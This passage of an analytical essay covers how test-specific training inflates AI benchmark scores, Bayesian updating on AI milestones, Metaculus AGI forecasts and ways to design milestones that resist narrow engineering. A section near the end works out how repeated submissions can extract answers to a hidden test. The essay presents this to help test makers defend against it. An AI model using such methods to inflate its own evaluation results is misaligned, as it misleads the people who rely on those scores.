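The newer models' lead over the older ones was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for MMLU on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K on about 600,000 math problems. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the extra training, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training.

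To check this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models, except those trained with the least computing, and compared them with the originals. The fine-tuned copies led by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. Training both groups further on the same data removed the fine-tuned copies' lead.

They also changed the format of the questions. In the fill-in format, a model doesn't see a list of options, and its answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points. (The ARC Challenge is a set of school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles.)

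| Test | Fill-in format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models answered multiple-choice questions better but didn't seem to have more knowledge. Memorizing the test answers can't easily explain this, because it should have raised scores in both formats.

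Several other apparent advances disappeared or shrank. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the same amount of computing, but afterwards the three families did about equally well. The improvement in the best scores available for a given amount of computing shrank to between a fifth and a sixth of its original size. Some sudden jumps in ability also depended on preparation. Without it, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training reached about $10^{22}$ computing operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to beat guessing at about $6\times10^{20}$, roughly one-seventeenth as much.

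After the adjustment, accuracy still rose with computing, even more regularly than before, and the equation explained 99% of the variance on MMLU. A modest improvement in the best scores also remained. Some newer models matched much larger models trained with a similar amount of computing. Llama 3 8B, for example, did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which costs far more to run.

Both sides can cite these results. Much of the newer models' lead came from training data that prepared them for the test, as Chollet would expect. But after accounting for that preparation, models' scores followed a regular trend and depended almost entirely on how much computing had gone into their training.

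The adjustment compares the underlying models, but a customer who uses a model as sold may care more about the unadjusted score. It also requires retraining each model, which outsiders often can't do with commercial ones, and many suitable examples, which hardly exist for tasks such as original research. Even when models are equally prepared for one task, their scores don't show how they would do on another.

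### Why the scores might agree

A common factor among models is weaker evidence of general ability than a common factor among people. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests, compared with the usual 40–60% in people. But people in such studies are a sample from a natural population, while companies design each new model to improve on earlier ones. Krakauer gives three reasons besides a shared ability that models' scores might rise together: later models are better at almost everything, most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and companies optimize for the same well-known tests.

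The time span of the data can have a large effect. Epoch AI warns that tests covering many years will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Size has a similar effect. Suppose that two tests have a correlation of 0.68 and that each has a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of computing used in training. Among models with the same amount of computing, the correlation between the tests would be only

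$$\frac{0.68-0.8^2}{1-0.8^2}\approx 0.11 .$$

This wouldn't prove that the common factor is an illusion. More computing might improve a single general ability, or it might help a model learn many separate skills. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises steadily with the logarithm of the amount of computing within each family of models, as one would expect in either case.

Krakauer partly dealt with the problem of time by dividing the models into four periods. On a set of four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, so differences between years can't be the whole explanation. The figure was 64% for models released from September 2024 onward. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialized as reasoning models arrived, but acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm this. The last group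 contained only four models, and with so few, even four unrelated tests would produce a first component of around 60% by chance, so the drop is very weak evidence of specialization.

Chollet, who compares intelligence to physical fitness, would not be surprised by a common factor. People's results in running, swimming and throwing would probably be correlated, but even the fittest person isn't adapted to live in the ocean or on Venus. He argues that a common factor describes ability only within the range of tasks tested. Similarly, the correlations found among general language models can't be applied to a program built for one test, such as the small networks that solve ARC puzzles and nothing else.

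The correlations between test scores suggest that if a model developed for general use does well on several kinds of test, it will probably do well on another test of a familiar kind. The evidence is much weaker for tasks that companies have had no reason to work on.

### Why efficiency is hard to measure

Chollet's approach avoids this problem only if testers know what a system has already learned. He accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge is generally impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge. That rules out most of the comparisons people want to make. A language model has been trained on far more text than any person could read, and companies seldom disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to compare two models' prior knowledge.

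Tasks that are new to everyone are also hard to find. A puzzle with a new rule may still resemble thousands of puzzles in the training data, as Gemini 3's familiarity with ARC's color code suggests. A model that solves it after three examples may have learned the rule efficiently, or its training may already have covered most of the answer.

Chollet's position has developed since 2019. He and his colleagues accept that reasoning models have made genuine progress, but think that a model's reasoning is still tied to the knowledge it contains, in a way that human reasoning isn't. They think AI can reliably automate a field if the training text covers it well enough and there is a way to check the answers. Extending AI to more fields therefore depends on how much people are willing to spend on collecting knowledge and building ways to check results.

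This is close to Epoch AI's contingent world, in which developers have to pay for every improvement. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to the number of tasks developers could cover, so capabilities could keep improving across the board as long as developers keep funding the work. In the deep world, models would also improve at tasks that nobody had paid to cover.

### Evidence that would divide the two sides

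More correlations between well-known tests won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Three experiments would be more informative.

| Experiment | If a shared ability drives scores | If developers buy each skill separately |
|---|---|---|
| Give finished models an unusual new test | General level predicts the ranking well | General level predicts the ranking poorly |
| Train one copy of a model further in a single field | Scores also rise in unrelated fields | Scores rise mainly in that field |
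| Give every model the same short practice on a new task | Models with a higher general level learn faster | General level has little to do with learning speed |

Epoch AI proposes the first experiment but points out that nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model. Testers could reduce the problem by writing the test after the models were finished, and by comparing models of similar age and size so that differences in age or size didn't create a correlation. They should also publish the results whatever they are, because tests on which the leading models do badly tend to attract the most attention, which could make general ability look weaker than it is.

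The second experiment tests cause and effect directly. A company could give one of two copies of a model extra practice in coding, then test both on law, chemistry and visual puzzles. Many companies already pay for training in particular industries. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the second component, but notes that such training might still improve unrelated skills. The companies are in the best position to find out, since they can measure every skill before and after.

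The third experiment would combine the method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues with Chollet's interest in efficiency. Testers could measure each model's score after 0, 10 and 100 examples of a new task. The starting score would show roughly how much the model already knew, and the increase would show how much it learned. Every model would have to start near the guessing level, because a model that starts at 90% has little room to improve. Even then, the task might not be new to every model. As the multiple-choice results showed, a model with a low starting score may have much of the knowledge it needs and lack only practice with the format.

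## How far to change a forecast when a milestone falls

Those experiments would take months, but people who forecast AI progress have to react as soon as a company announces that its system has reached a milestone. The standard tool is *Bayes' theorem*, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on how likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

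### The calculation

1. Fix the hypothesis. "AI is getting close" is too vague. "This system would do well on most tasks that nobody prepared it for" is better, because it could turn out to be false.
2. Estimate how likely a pass was if the hypothesis is true, given the work that went into passing.
3. Estimate how likely a pass was if the hypothesis is false, given the same work.
4. Divide the first probability by the second to get the likelihood ratio.
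5. Multiply the prior odds by this ratio, and turn the result back into a probability:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{false})},\qquad \text{probability}=\frac{\text{odds}}{1+\text{odds}} .$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 10% chance of being general, or odds of 1 to 9. (The probabilities here are invented.) If nobody prepared the system for the test, a general system might pass with probability 0.6 and a narrow one with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 12, so a pass raises the odds to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. For a failure, the ratio is 0.4/0.95, or 0.42, and the probability falls to 4.5%.

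Now suppose the developers targeted the test heavily, which raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.5. The ratio for a pass is only 1.9, so a pass should raise the forecast from 10% to 17%. The ratio for a failure is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so a failure should lower the forecast from 10% to 1.1%.

Engineering a system for a specific milestone makes success weaker evidence of general capability and failure stronger evidence against it. With enough preparation, a narrow system passes half the time, so a pass does little to rule out a narrow system. A general system with the same preparation should almost never fail, so a failure suggests that the system is narrow.

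These two effects are connected. In Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the rule is that the average of one's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal one's present belief. In the heavily targeted case, the forecaster expects a pass 54.5% of the time, and

$$0.545\times17.4\%+0.455\times1.1\%\approx10\% .$$

A result that people expect can't justify a large change in their forecasts. People often make the mistake of planning to raise an estimate after a pass but leave it unchanged after a failure. Anyone with that plan should have started with a higher estimate.

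### How much the assumptions matter

The table keeps the 10% prior and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance of a pass if general | Chance of a pass if narrow | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 3.2 | 26% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 17% | 1.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 12% | 2.7% |
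| 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 15% | 4.3% |

Errors in small probabilities change the forecast most. If a narrow system's chance of passing is 10% rather than 5%, the belief in general capability after a pass drops from 57% to 40%, and few people can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 10% one. Reading some of the test items before estimating that chance helps, because a test's makers may describe it as harder than it is.

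In the last row, a well-prepared general system would still fail one time in five, so a failure lowers the estimate only to 4.3%, about the same as without targeting. A failure is strong evidence only if a general system with that preparation would almost certainly have passed. It also has to come from a real attempt. We learn little when a milestone stays unmet for years because nobody is working on it.

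The new forecast also depends on the prior. A forecaster who starts at 30% should go to 84% if the system reached the milestone without being engineered for it, and to 45% if it was heavily engineered for it.

Someone who doesn't know whether the developers targeted the test should average the probabilities of passing, not the likelihood ratios. If heavy targeting and no targeting are equally likely, a general system passes with probability 0.775 and a narrow one with probability 0.275, so the ratio is 2.8 and the new belief is 24%. Averaging the ratios of 12 and 1.9 would give about 7 and a belief of 44%, which is much too high.

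### An update written down in advance

Forecasters rarely publish their likelihood ratios, but one well-known bet comes close. In early 2022 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* puts his probability at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. It also says that a gold medal would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

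That moves the odds from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, so he was using a likelihood ratio of 2. His numbers also imply what he should have concluded if no AI had won. With an 8% chance of moving up to 40%, the other 92% has to bring the average back to 25%:

$$\frac{0.25-0.08\times0.40}{0.92}\approx 23.7\% .$$

So four years without a gold medal should have lowered his forecast by just over one percentage point. The credit for the bet was just as lopsided. Yudkowsky had given an AI win twice the probability that Christiano had, so a win would double his odds against Christiano as a forecaster, a gain of one bit. If no AI won, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit.

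Christiano also thought a gold medal would be weak evidence about whether AI progress is continuous, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was hardly a trend to break. A silver medal would not change his view at all.

One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought 8% was too low because a system could be built specifically for the contest. Programs could already solve most geometry problems mechanically, and some equations and inequalities suited them too. He estimated that a purpose-built system might score 35 out of 42 on the 2015 exam paper without being remotely able to solve the hardest problem. His argument concerns the second probability in the ratio, the chance of a pass without the wider ability.

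The models that won gold in 2025 were language models rather than sets of special solvers, so the commenter's worry applies to them less than he might have expected. But both missed the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. Christiano had written that a gold without the hardest problems would change his forecast somewhat less, so anyone can see that the result justified a little less than the full change from 25% to 40%.

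### Estimating the effort

The probability that a narrow system passes depends on how hard people have tried to build one. Four kinds of evidence help to estimate it.

*Prize money* is the minimum a winner stands to gain. A company that can put a record score in a product announcement may gain far more, so a small prize doesn't mean that little effort went into the result.

*The number of teams* matters because the news is usually about whichever team did best. If each of $n$ teams independently has a chance $q$ of passing with a narrow system, the chance that at least one does is

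$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If each team has an independent 2% chance of reaching a milestone, the chance that at least one does is 33% with 20 teams and 64% with 50. But teams are seldom independent. The 2025 ARC contest attracted 1,455 teams, many of which probably made a brief attempt or reused published code, so the number to use in this calculation is much smaller.

*Years since the naming* should include only years when people were working on the test. The Winograd challenge had eight years of fairly steady work before a system reached 90%. Montezuma's Revenge has been a milestone for longer than ARC-AGI-3, but interest seems to have faded after the 2018 headlines, so counting every year since its first use would overstate the effort.

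*Ablations* are the most useful because they can replace a guess with a measurement. Suppose testers run a system with and without the parts made for the test, and any system that can pass without them can also pass with them. The numbers from the first example then give three possible results.

| Result | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
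| Passes without the special parts | 0.60 | 0.05 | 57% |
| Passes only with them | 0.35 | 0.45 | 8% |
| Fails even with them | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1% |

In the middle row, the forecaster ends up slightly below 10%, even though the system passed. The pass raises the forecast a little, but learning that the system couldn't pass without help lowers it by more. GPT-4.5's Turing test results resemble this row, since it won 73% of its games with a persona and 36% without one. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is nearer the first row, because ARC Prize measured a score of 62.7% even without OpenAI's memory settings.

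Forecasters can also set a limit on task-specific engineering in advance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for example, includes a prediction about playing Pokémon or a similar game "with no special fine-tuning and only a generic scaffold" (harness). A pass under those terms would justify a ratio close to the untargeted one.

### Four passes with one cause

The likelihood ratios for several passes can be multiplied only if the passes are independent once we know whether the system is general. Among narrow systems, for example, those that pass one test must be no more likely than the rest to pass the next. If the passes are independent in this sense, four heavily targeted passes, each with a ratio of 1.9, give $1.9^4\approx13$ and raise a 10% belief to 59%.

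Real systems are unlikely to behave like this. A narrow system that passed one famous test probably came from a company with the money, data and motive to prepare for the others. The correct ratio takes each pass in turn, given the ones before it:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{4}\frac{P(E_i\mid \text{general},E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})}{P(E_i\mid \text{narrow},E_1,\dots,E_{i-1})} .$$

In the extreme case, half of all narrow systems come from companies that prepare for everything and pass all four tests, while the other half fail all four. A narrow system is then as likely to pass all four tests as to pass any one of them. If a general system's rare failures also occur together, the ratio after four passes is still 1.9 and the belief is still 17%, the same as after one pass.

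The truth is probably in between. Suppose that after the first pass, a narrow system has an 80% chance of passing each later test and a general one has a 98% chance. Each later pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The combined ratio is 3.5, which gives a belief of 28%. We can't tell which case we are in from the correlations between models' test scores, because either shared preparation or shared ability could produce them.

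Passing another test adds the most evidence of general capability when preparing for the earlier tests would not have helped with it. Winograd schemas and SAT problems are both short written questions, and training a model on large amounts of text and many practice questions prepares it for both. Exploring the video game Montezuma's Revenge requires a long series of actions guided by moving images. If the same model could also do that without special training, it would be much stronger evidence than passing another written exam.

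### The same pass and the other two hypotheses

A forecaster who stops at 17% may miss most of the information in a targeted pass. The pass can be much stronger evidence about whether the method extends to other tasks and whether the field can now engineer a system for a named task cheaply. Each hypothesis needs its own prior and its own probabilities, and different details of the result matter for each.

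| Hypothesis | Prior | What happened | Probability if true | Probability if false | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system is general | 10% | A heavily targeted pass | 0.95 | 0.5 | 17% |
| The method extends to other tasks | 30% | A pass with little domain knowledge | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% |
| The field can engineer named tasks cheaply | 30% | A pass by a small team within a year | 0.7 | 0.1 | 75% |

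The change in the second hypothesis depends on how the system got its skill. A method that learned from examples, with few facts built in by hand, would rarely succeed if it suited only one test. RoBERTa passed the Winograd schemas with such a method, and much of its skill came from training on general text. If engineers wrote the solution themselves, as Unizen did for ASI-Bench, a pass is about as likely whether or not the programs would work elsewhere, so the ratio is close to 1 and the belief stays near 30%.

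An expensive pass can count against the third hypothesis, that named tasks are cheap to engineer. Suppose a large team needs ten years to pass, and this had a 10% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so belief in the hypothesis falls from 30% to about 10%. The relevant cost is that of developing the system, not the price per question.

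The claim about the field also covers named tasks in general, so a forecaster has to count the tests that small teams tried and failed as well as the passes reported in the news.

### How the Metaculus forecast moved

The Metaculus question on "weakly general AI" shows how a large group of forecasters has handled these problems. By early 2026, some observers thought the question was nearly settled. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted in February that AI had met three of the four conditions. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

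The forecast moved later over roughly the same period. The middle half in the table runs from the date by which forecasters gave success a 25% chance to the date by which they gave it a 75% chance.

| Date of copy | Median forecast | Middle half | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around New Year 2025 | December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 | Anthony |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | Anthony |
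| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | – | Anthony |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | Metaculus |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | – | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | Metaculus |

The forecast had moved much further before that. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast made in early 2020.

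Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved 16 months later in only 11 months, which looks like growing pessimism. Most of it may simply reflect the passing of time. In August 2025 forecasters put a quarter of their probability on dates before 9 January 2026. If that day came and they were sure no system had qualified, they had to spread the quarter over later dates. Doing this in proportion moves the median to what used to be the 62.5% point, because

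$$25\%+\tfrac12\times75\%=62.5\% .$$

In the August forecast, that point lay between April 2027 (50%) and June 2030 (75%), probably in 2028. A forecaster whose view of AI had not changed would therefore have ended up near the July 2026 median.

The median then moved almost a year earlier in three months. The timing fits the release of Astra and the video of it playing Montezuma's Revenge, though forecasters don't have to give reasons. The median for the site's harder question, on the first "general" AI system, also moved, from February 2033 in June to November 2030 in October, so forecasters seem to have changed their view of AI progress in general rather than reacting only to the game.

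### Ability and resolution

Mollick's count is a reasonable judgment about ability, since the leading models of early 2026 could probably have met the three written conditions, but it doesn't show that the question's terms were met. He named three different models, while the question asks for one system. OpenAI's published Winograd scores for GPT-3 fell just short of the required 90%, and they came from the original sentences rather than a robust version. GPT-4.5 passed a Turing test with casual judges in five-minute chats, and outsiders don't know how many SAT exams GPT-4 had trained on.

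A forecast of when a question will resolve combines two beliefs. Let $a$ be the probability that a capable system exists by some date, $d$ the probability that the question resolves if one does, and $f$ the probability that it resolves by mistake if none does. The chance of resolution is

$$a\,d+(1-a)\,f .$$

A forecaster might be 80% sure that a system has the ability, but think that, even if it does, there is only a 30% chance ($d$) that anyone will demonstrate all four feats to the judges' satisfaction. With a 5% chance that the question mistakenly resolves "yes" if the system lacks the ability, the forecast is 25%. If a company then announces a full public attempt and $d$ rises to 70%, the forecast rises to 57%, although the forecaster is still 80% sure that the system has the ability.

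Forecasts for the game alone suggest that people were considering more than ability. On Metaculus, the median forecast for an AI that learns Montezuma's Revenge in 30 minutes was at one point January 2026, more than ten months before the earliest median in the table for the full question. If the game had been the only obstacle, the dates should have been closer. But a program built for that game could satisfy the game question without satisfying the full one, and far fewer people had answered the game question.

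Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, made the distinction openly. On the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. Another refused to bet because the question would resolve based on whether "industry experts" agreed, and this trader considered such experts biased.

Oddly, the October 2026 forecast also put its 25% point at 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Some users may not have updated their forecasts, but the date isn't necessarily an error. The rules of the harder question, which Manifold reproduces, backdate a resolution to the day somebody first described the successful system in public. If the judges treat this question the same way, a system that already exists could still be judged to have met it in September.

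A resolution also doesn't settle whether the system is general. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether its creator will be willing to call the system that resolves the Metaculus question AGI. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but only seven people had traded.

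## Writing a milestone that is hard to engineer for

People who write milestones can avoid some of these arguments by making them harder for a narrow system to pass. The nine main ways to do this are listed below, roughly in the order the choices come up, beginning with the tasks, then the conditions for attempting them, and then the scoring.

| Design choice | What it blocks | What it costs | How developers get around it |
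|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal tasks only at scoring | Solutions written or memorized in advance | Outsiders can't check the tasks for faults | Training on artificial look-alikes, as with ARC's private sets |
| Hold back whole families of tasks | Preparation for one type of task | Results are harder to compare between years | Methods that suit every task the format allows |
| Use each task once | Leaks from earlier rounds | Somebody has to write new tasks every time | Preparing for the format, which stays the same |
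| Generate variants by program | Memorized levels and answers | Some variants may be faulty or too alike | Handwritten knowledge of rules that never change |
| Limit computing and practice | Brute force and very slow learning | A capable but slow system may fail | Training beforehand, if the limit covers only the test |
| Fix one general harness | Strategies supplied by outside software | Some models suffer more than others | Training the model itself on the test's public tasks |
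| Require one system for all tasks | Separate programs behind one menu | Useful specialized systems can't enter | Building several methods into one program |
| Have outsiders do the scoring | Selective or mistaken self-reports | Money, and access to the system | Submitting many versions, as on Chatbot Arena |
| Require disclosure | Hidden preparation | Companies may stay away to protect secrets | Labels that readers overlook, as with Llama 4 |

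Sticky actions on Atari games and the adversarial filtering of WinoGrande are narrower defenses, each against one known kind of shortcut.

### Games that nobody has seen

The International General Game Playing Competition uses the first choice in the table. It began in 2005, sponsored by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. In *The International General Game Playing Competition*, Genesereth and Björnsson (2013) explain that a program receives the rules of a game, written in a logical language, only when the match begins. It gets some time to study them, then tens of seconds for each move. The games include checkers on a cylindrical board and tic-tac-toe on nine boards at once. The 2007 preliminaries covered more than 40 games in eight days, according to CADIA, the Reykjavik University laboratory whose program won that year.

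Since entrants couldn't write a strategy for a particular game, they wrote strategies for games in general. Cluneplayer, the first winner, used rules of thumb such as leaving the opponent few legal moves, and played practice games before each match to find out which of these rules of thumb suited the game. The next year's final used a version of checkers with forced moves. Cluneplayer put too much weight on limiting its opponent's moves, and the best way it could find to do so was to sacrifice its own pieces.

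CadiaPlayer won in 2007, 2008 and 2012 with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and prefers moves with good average results. By 2013 almost every entrant used some version of it. The winning methods were general across a narrow class of games, in which the number of positions was finite and players knew all the rules and could see the whole state of play. Genesereth and Björnsson concede that the technology had not yet found widespread use outside the contest.

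Starting in 2014, the General Video Game AI competition applied the same idea to simple arcade games. *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier car-racing contest in which entries got faster but relied more and more on engineering for that one game. The founders of the new contest wanted to make such engineering impossible, so the organizers wrote new games for each event, usually ten with five levels each. Programs did not receive the rules. In the planning track, they could simulate the results of their actions but had only 40 milliseconds to choose each one.

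A program called YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests from 2014 to 2018. It starts with a systematic search and switches to Monte Carlo tree search if the game turns out to involve chance. Its programmers did not write it for any particular game, but they knew that the games would be small and two-dimensional, that some would involve chance and that a simulator would be available. YOLOBOT could therefore play any game in the contest's format, but nothing else. The time limit doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle for such programs. When one study gave a standard Monte Carlo program up to 30 times as much computing, the program's results improved only slightly.

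The learning track had no simulator. In 2018 the organizers published three games with two levels each and scored programs on three hidden levels per game. The only two entries came from the same group, and the winner scored about as well as a program that chose actions at random. For comparison, the organizers also ran a standard deep-learning program. On the first game, it scored −1 and 0.3 on two of the hidden levels and 61.5 on the other, which was so similar to a public level that hiding it had made little difference. The choice of public levels also matters. *Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) found that some sets of training levels prepared programs for the remaining levels better than others did.

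### New levels of a known game

Writing new games by hand takes a lot of work, so some test makers have a program generate new levels of the same game. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Procgen, a set of 16 games. They trained programs on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new ones. In almost every game, programs trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) had also found a large gap in a study of four games.

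In another experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained programs on levels in a fixed order, as in an Atari game. In most games, the programs learned to get through the first several levels. But when the researchers gave them levels in random order, they found that the programs had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general. The same could be true of a program that does well on Montezuma's Revenge, because the game's rooms never change and sticky actions affect only the timing.

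Generating new levels for each game does not stop developers from building knowledge of the rules into a program. NetHack, a text-based dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, builds a new dungeon for every game, and a player who dies has to start again. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with 483 registered entrants, who could submit either programs that learned to play or programs written by hand. The final ranking used the median score over 4,096 games, and the starting character varied between games.

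Handwritten programs took the first three places. The best had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network, which used the network only for fighting and handwritten rules for everything else. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold lead over neural programs, perhaps because it leaves out such hybrids.

The winner, AutoAscend, had separate routines for combat, healing, food and much else. For example, it prayed when it was fainting from hunger, but waited at least 500 turns between prayers. Tactics like this work in every dungeon, and players have published long guides to them. A contest that also changed the rules between games, as General Game Playing does, would have made these tactics much less useful.

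AutoAscend's method was specific to NetHack, but it did not come close to winning. Its median score of 5,300 was just above a beginner's, while people who win average about 7 million. Some entrants prepared for the scoring rather than the game, protecting their median by keeping weak characters on the top floors, away from dangerous monsters. Many of those characters seem to have run out of food. An earlier handwritten program, BotHack, did win NetHack, but mostly by using an exploit that does not work in the current version, according to *LuckyMera* (2023).

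### Describing a secret test

A secret test still needs a public description of what the system will receive, what actions it can take and what counts as success. Otherwise, the system may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. In the 2018 learning track, for instance, the organizers could not run three of their own comparison programs on one game because its levels had different screen sizes.

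But developers can prepare for anything in the description. When organizers announced small arcade games with a simulator, programmers wrote search methods for them. Other researchers generated artificial puzzles in the style of ARC after its makers announced colored grids. A vaguer description would give developers less to prepare for, but it would also make more failures unfair.

No solution is complete, but a broad description helps. If a test may include any computer task that an office worker could learn in a day, preparing for it is not very different from building a general system. The test makers must then choose a few tasks from an enormous range, and developers may complain that the choice favored a rival. Drawing tasks at random from a long list answers that complaint, but somebody still has to write the list. The test makers can also publish practice tasks from several families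 and take the scored tasks from other families, so that developers can learn the format without seeing the types of problem that will be scored. A pass still supports claims only about the range of tasks that the test could have included.

### What repeated scores give away

A simple case shows how much a team can learn from repeated scores on hidden tasks. Suppose a test has $n$ yes-or-no questions and a team submits $k$ sets of random answers. If a set scores below 50%, the team reverses every answer in it. It then takes a majority vote of all the sets on each question. When both numbers are large, its expected score is about

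$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 questions and 100 submissions, the team scores about 79% on a test it has never read, and would still score 50% on new questions. With 1,000 questions and the same number of submissions, it scores about 60%.

Few teams would do this deliberately, and it would not work on ARC's grids, but a team that keeps only the best of many versions uses the same information. Test makers can slow the leak of information by using more questions, allowing fewer submissions or rounding scores. The best protection is a second hidden set for the final result, as in the General Video Game AI competition. The NetHack organizers similarly allowed each finalist three submissions in a separate test phase.

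### Secrecy and outside checking

Keeping a benchmark secret makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Verified because its problems and tests were public, and a secret benchmark with the same faults might have kept producing misleading scores for years. A benchmark is also hard to keep secret once testers run commercial models on it. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge this risk for ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles.

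Using each test once solves much of this problem. The organizers keep the tasks secret until scoring, then publish them with the answers and a full record of what each system did. Before the test, they can publish a cryptographic hash of the task file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Outsiders can then confirm that the organizers did not adjust the tasks to suit a particular system. The International Mathematical Olympiad similarly sets new problems each year and publishes them afterwards, though without a hash. The drawback is that organizers need a new test every time, which may be harder or easier than the last.

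Disclosure rules can also be too strict. A proposed challenge for AI at the Olympiad required developers to publish their system before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky, quoted in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from counting a genuine success. The models that reached gold-medal level in 2025 were unreleased and would not have qualified. Requiring developers to describe their preparation confidentially to independent testers would have excluded fewer systems, but the public would have had to trust the testers.

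### The case for open tests

Researchers also use tests to improve their systems, and an open test is usually better for that because a hidden one gives them a score but no examples of what went wrong. The NetHack Challenge gave entrants the whole game and starter code, and the best neural entry improved on the organizers' 2020 baseline almost fivefold. During the contest, one team published a better starting program that anyone could train in under a day on a single graphics card. The ARC contests make the winning solutions public, so later teams can build on them, as NVARC did. The stricter learning track of the General Video Game AI competition attracted far less work. Two contests in 2019 drew two and three entries, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Observation for General Video Game Playing* (2020).

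A milestone can also be informative even if developers target it. If heavily prepared narrow systems pass a test 20% of the time and general systems pass it 90% of the time, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favor of generality. Making the test stricter might raise the ratio, but it could also mean that nobody runs it. A commenter on the forecasting question *In what year will we have AGI* points out that a system might be able to pass a test in a year when nobody attempts it.

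A failed attempt at the untargeted test in the earlier example lowered a 10% belief to 4.5%. But if there is only a 10% chance that anyone runs the test, a year without a pass lowers the belief to 9.5%. So it makes sense to have an open version of the test for research and a cheap, secret one for occasional measurement.

### The Metaculus question rewritten

One condition in the four-condition Metaculus question, the conversation test, already uses tasks that nobody knows in advance. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this condition is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one, where judges can ask whatever they think will expose the machine. The version below gives the other conditions some of the same protection against task-specific engineering.

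| Rewritten clause | Loophole it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty judges with experience of exposing chatbots each spend an hour with the system and a person. The system gets only the rules of the game, and at least half of the judges must take it for the human. | Casual judges, small panels and persona prompts | Training a persona into the model |
| Experts write 200 new pairs of Winograd sentences after the developers submit the system. It must get as many pairs right as the average person. | Memorized items, artifacts in old sets and credit for only one twin | Practice on thousands of similar sentences |
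| The system takes a new exam from images of the pages, in a subject drawn that day from a list of 30. It must reach the 75th percentile of human candidates. | Preparation for one exam, and a limit on training data that outsiders can't check | Familiarity with written exams in general |
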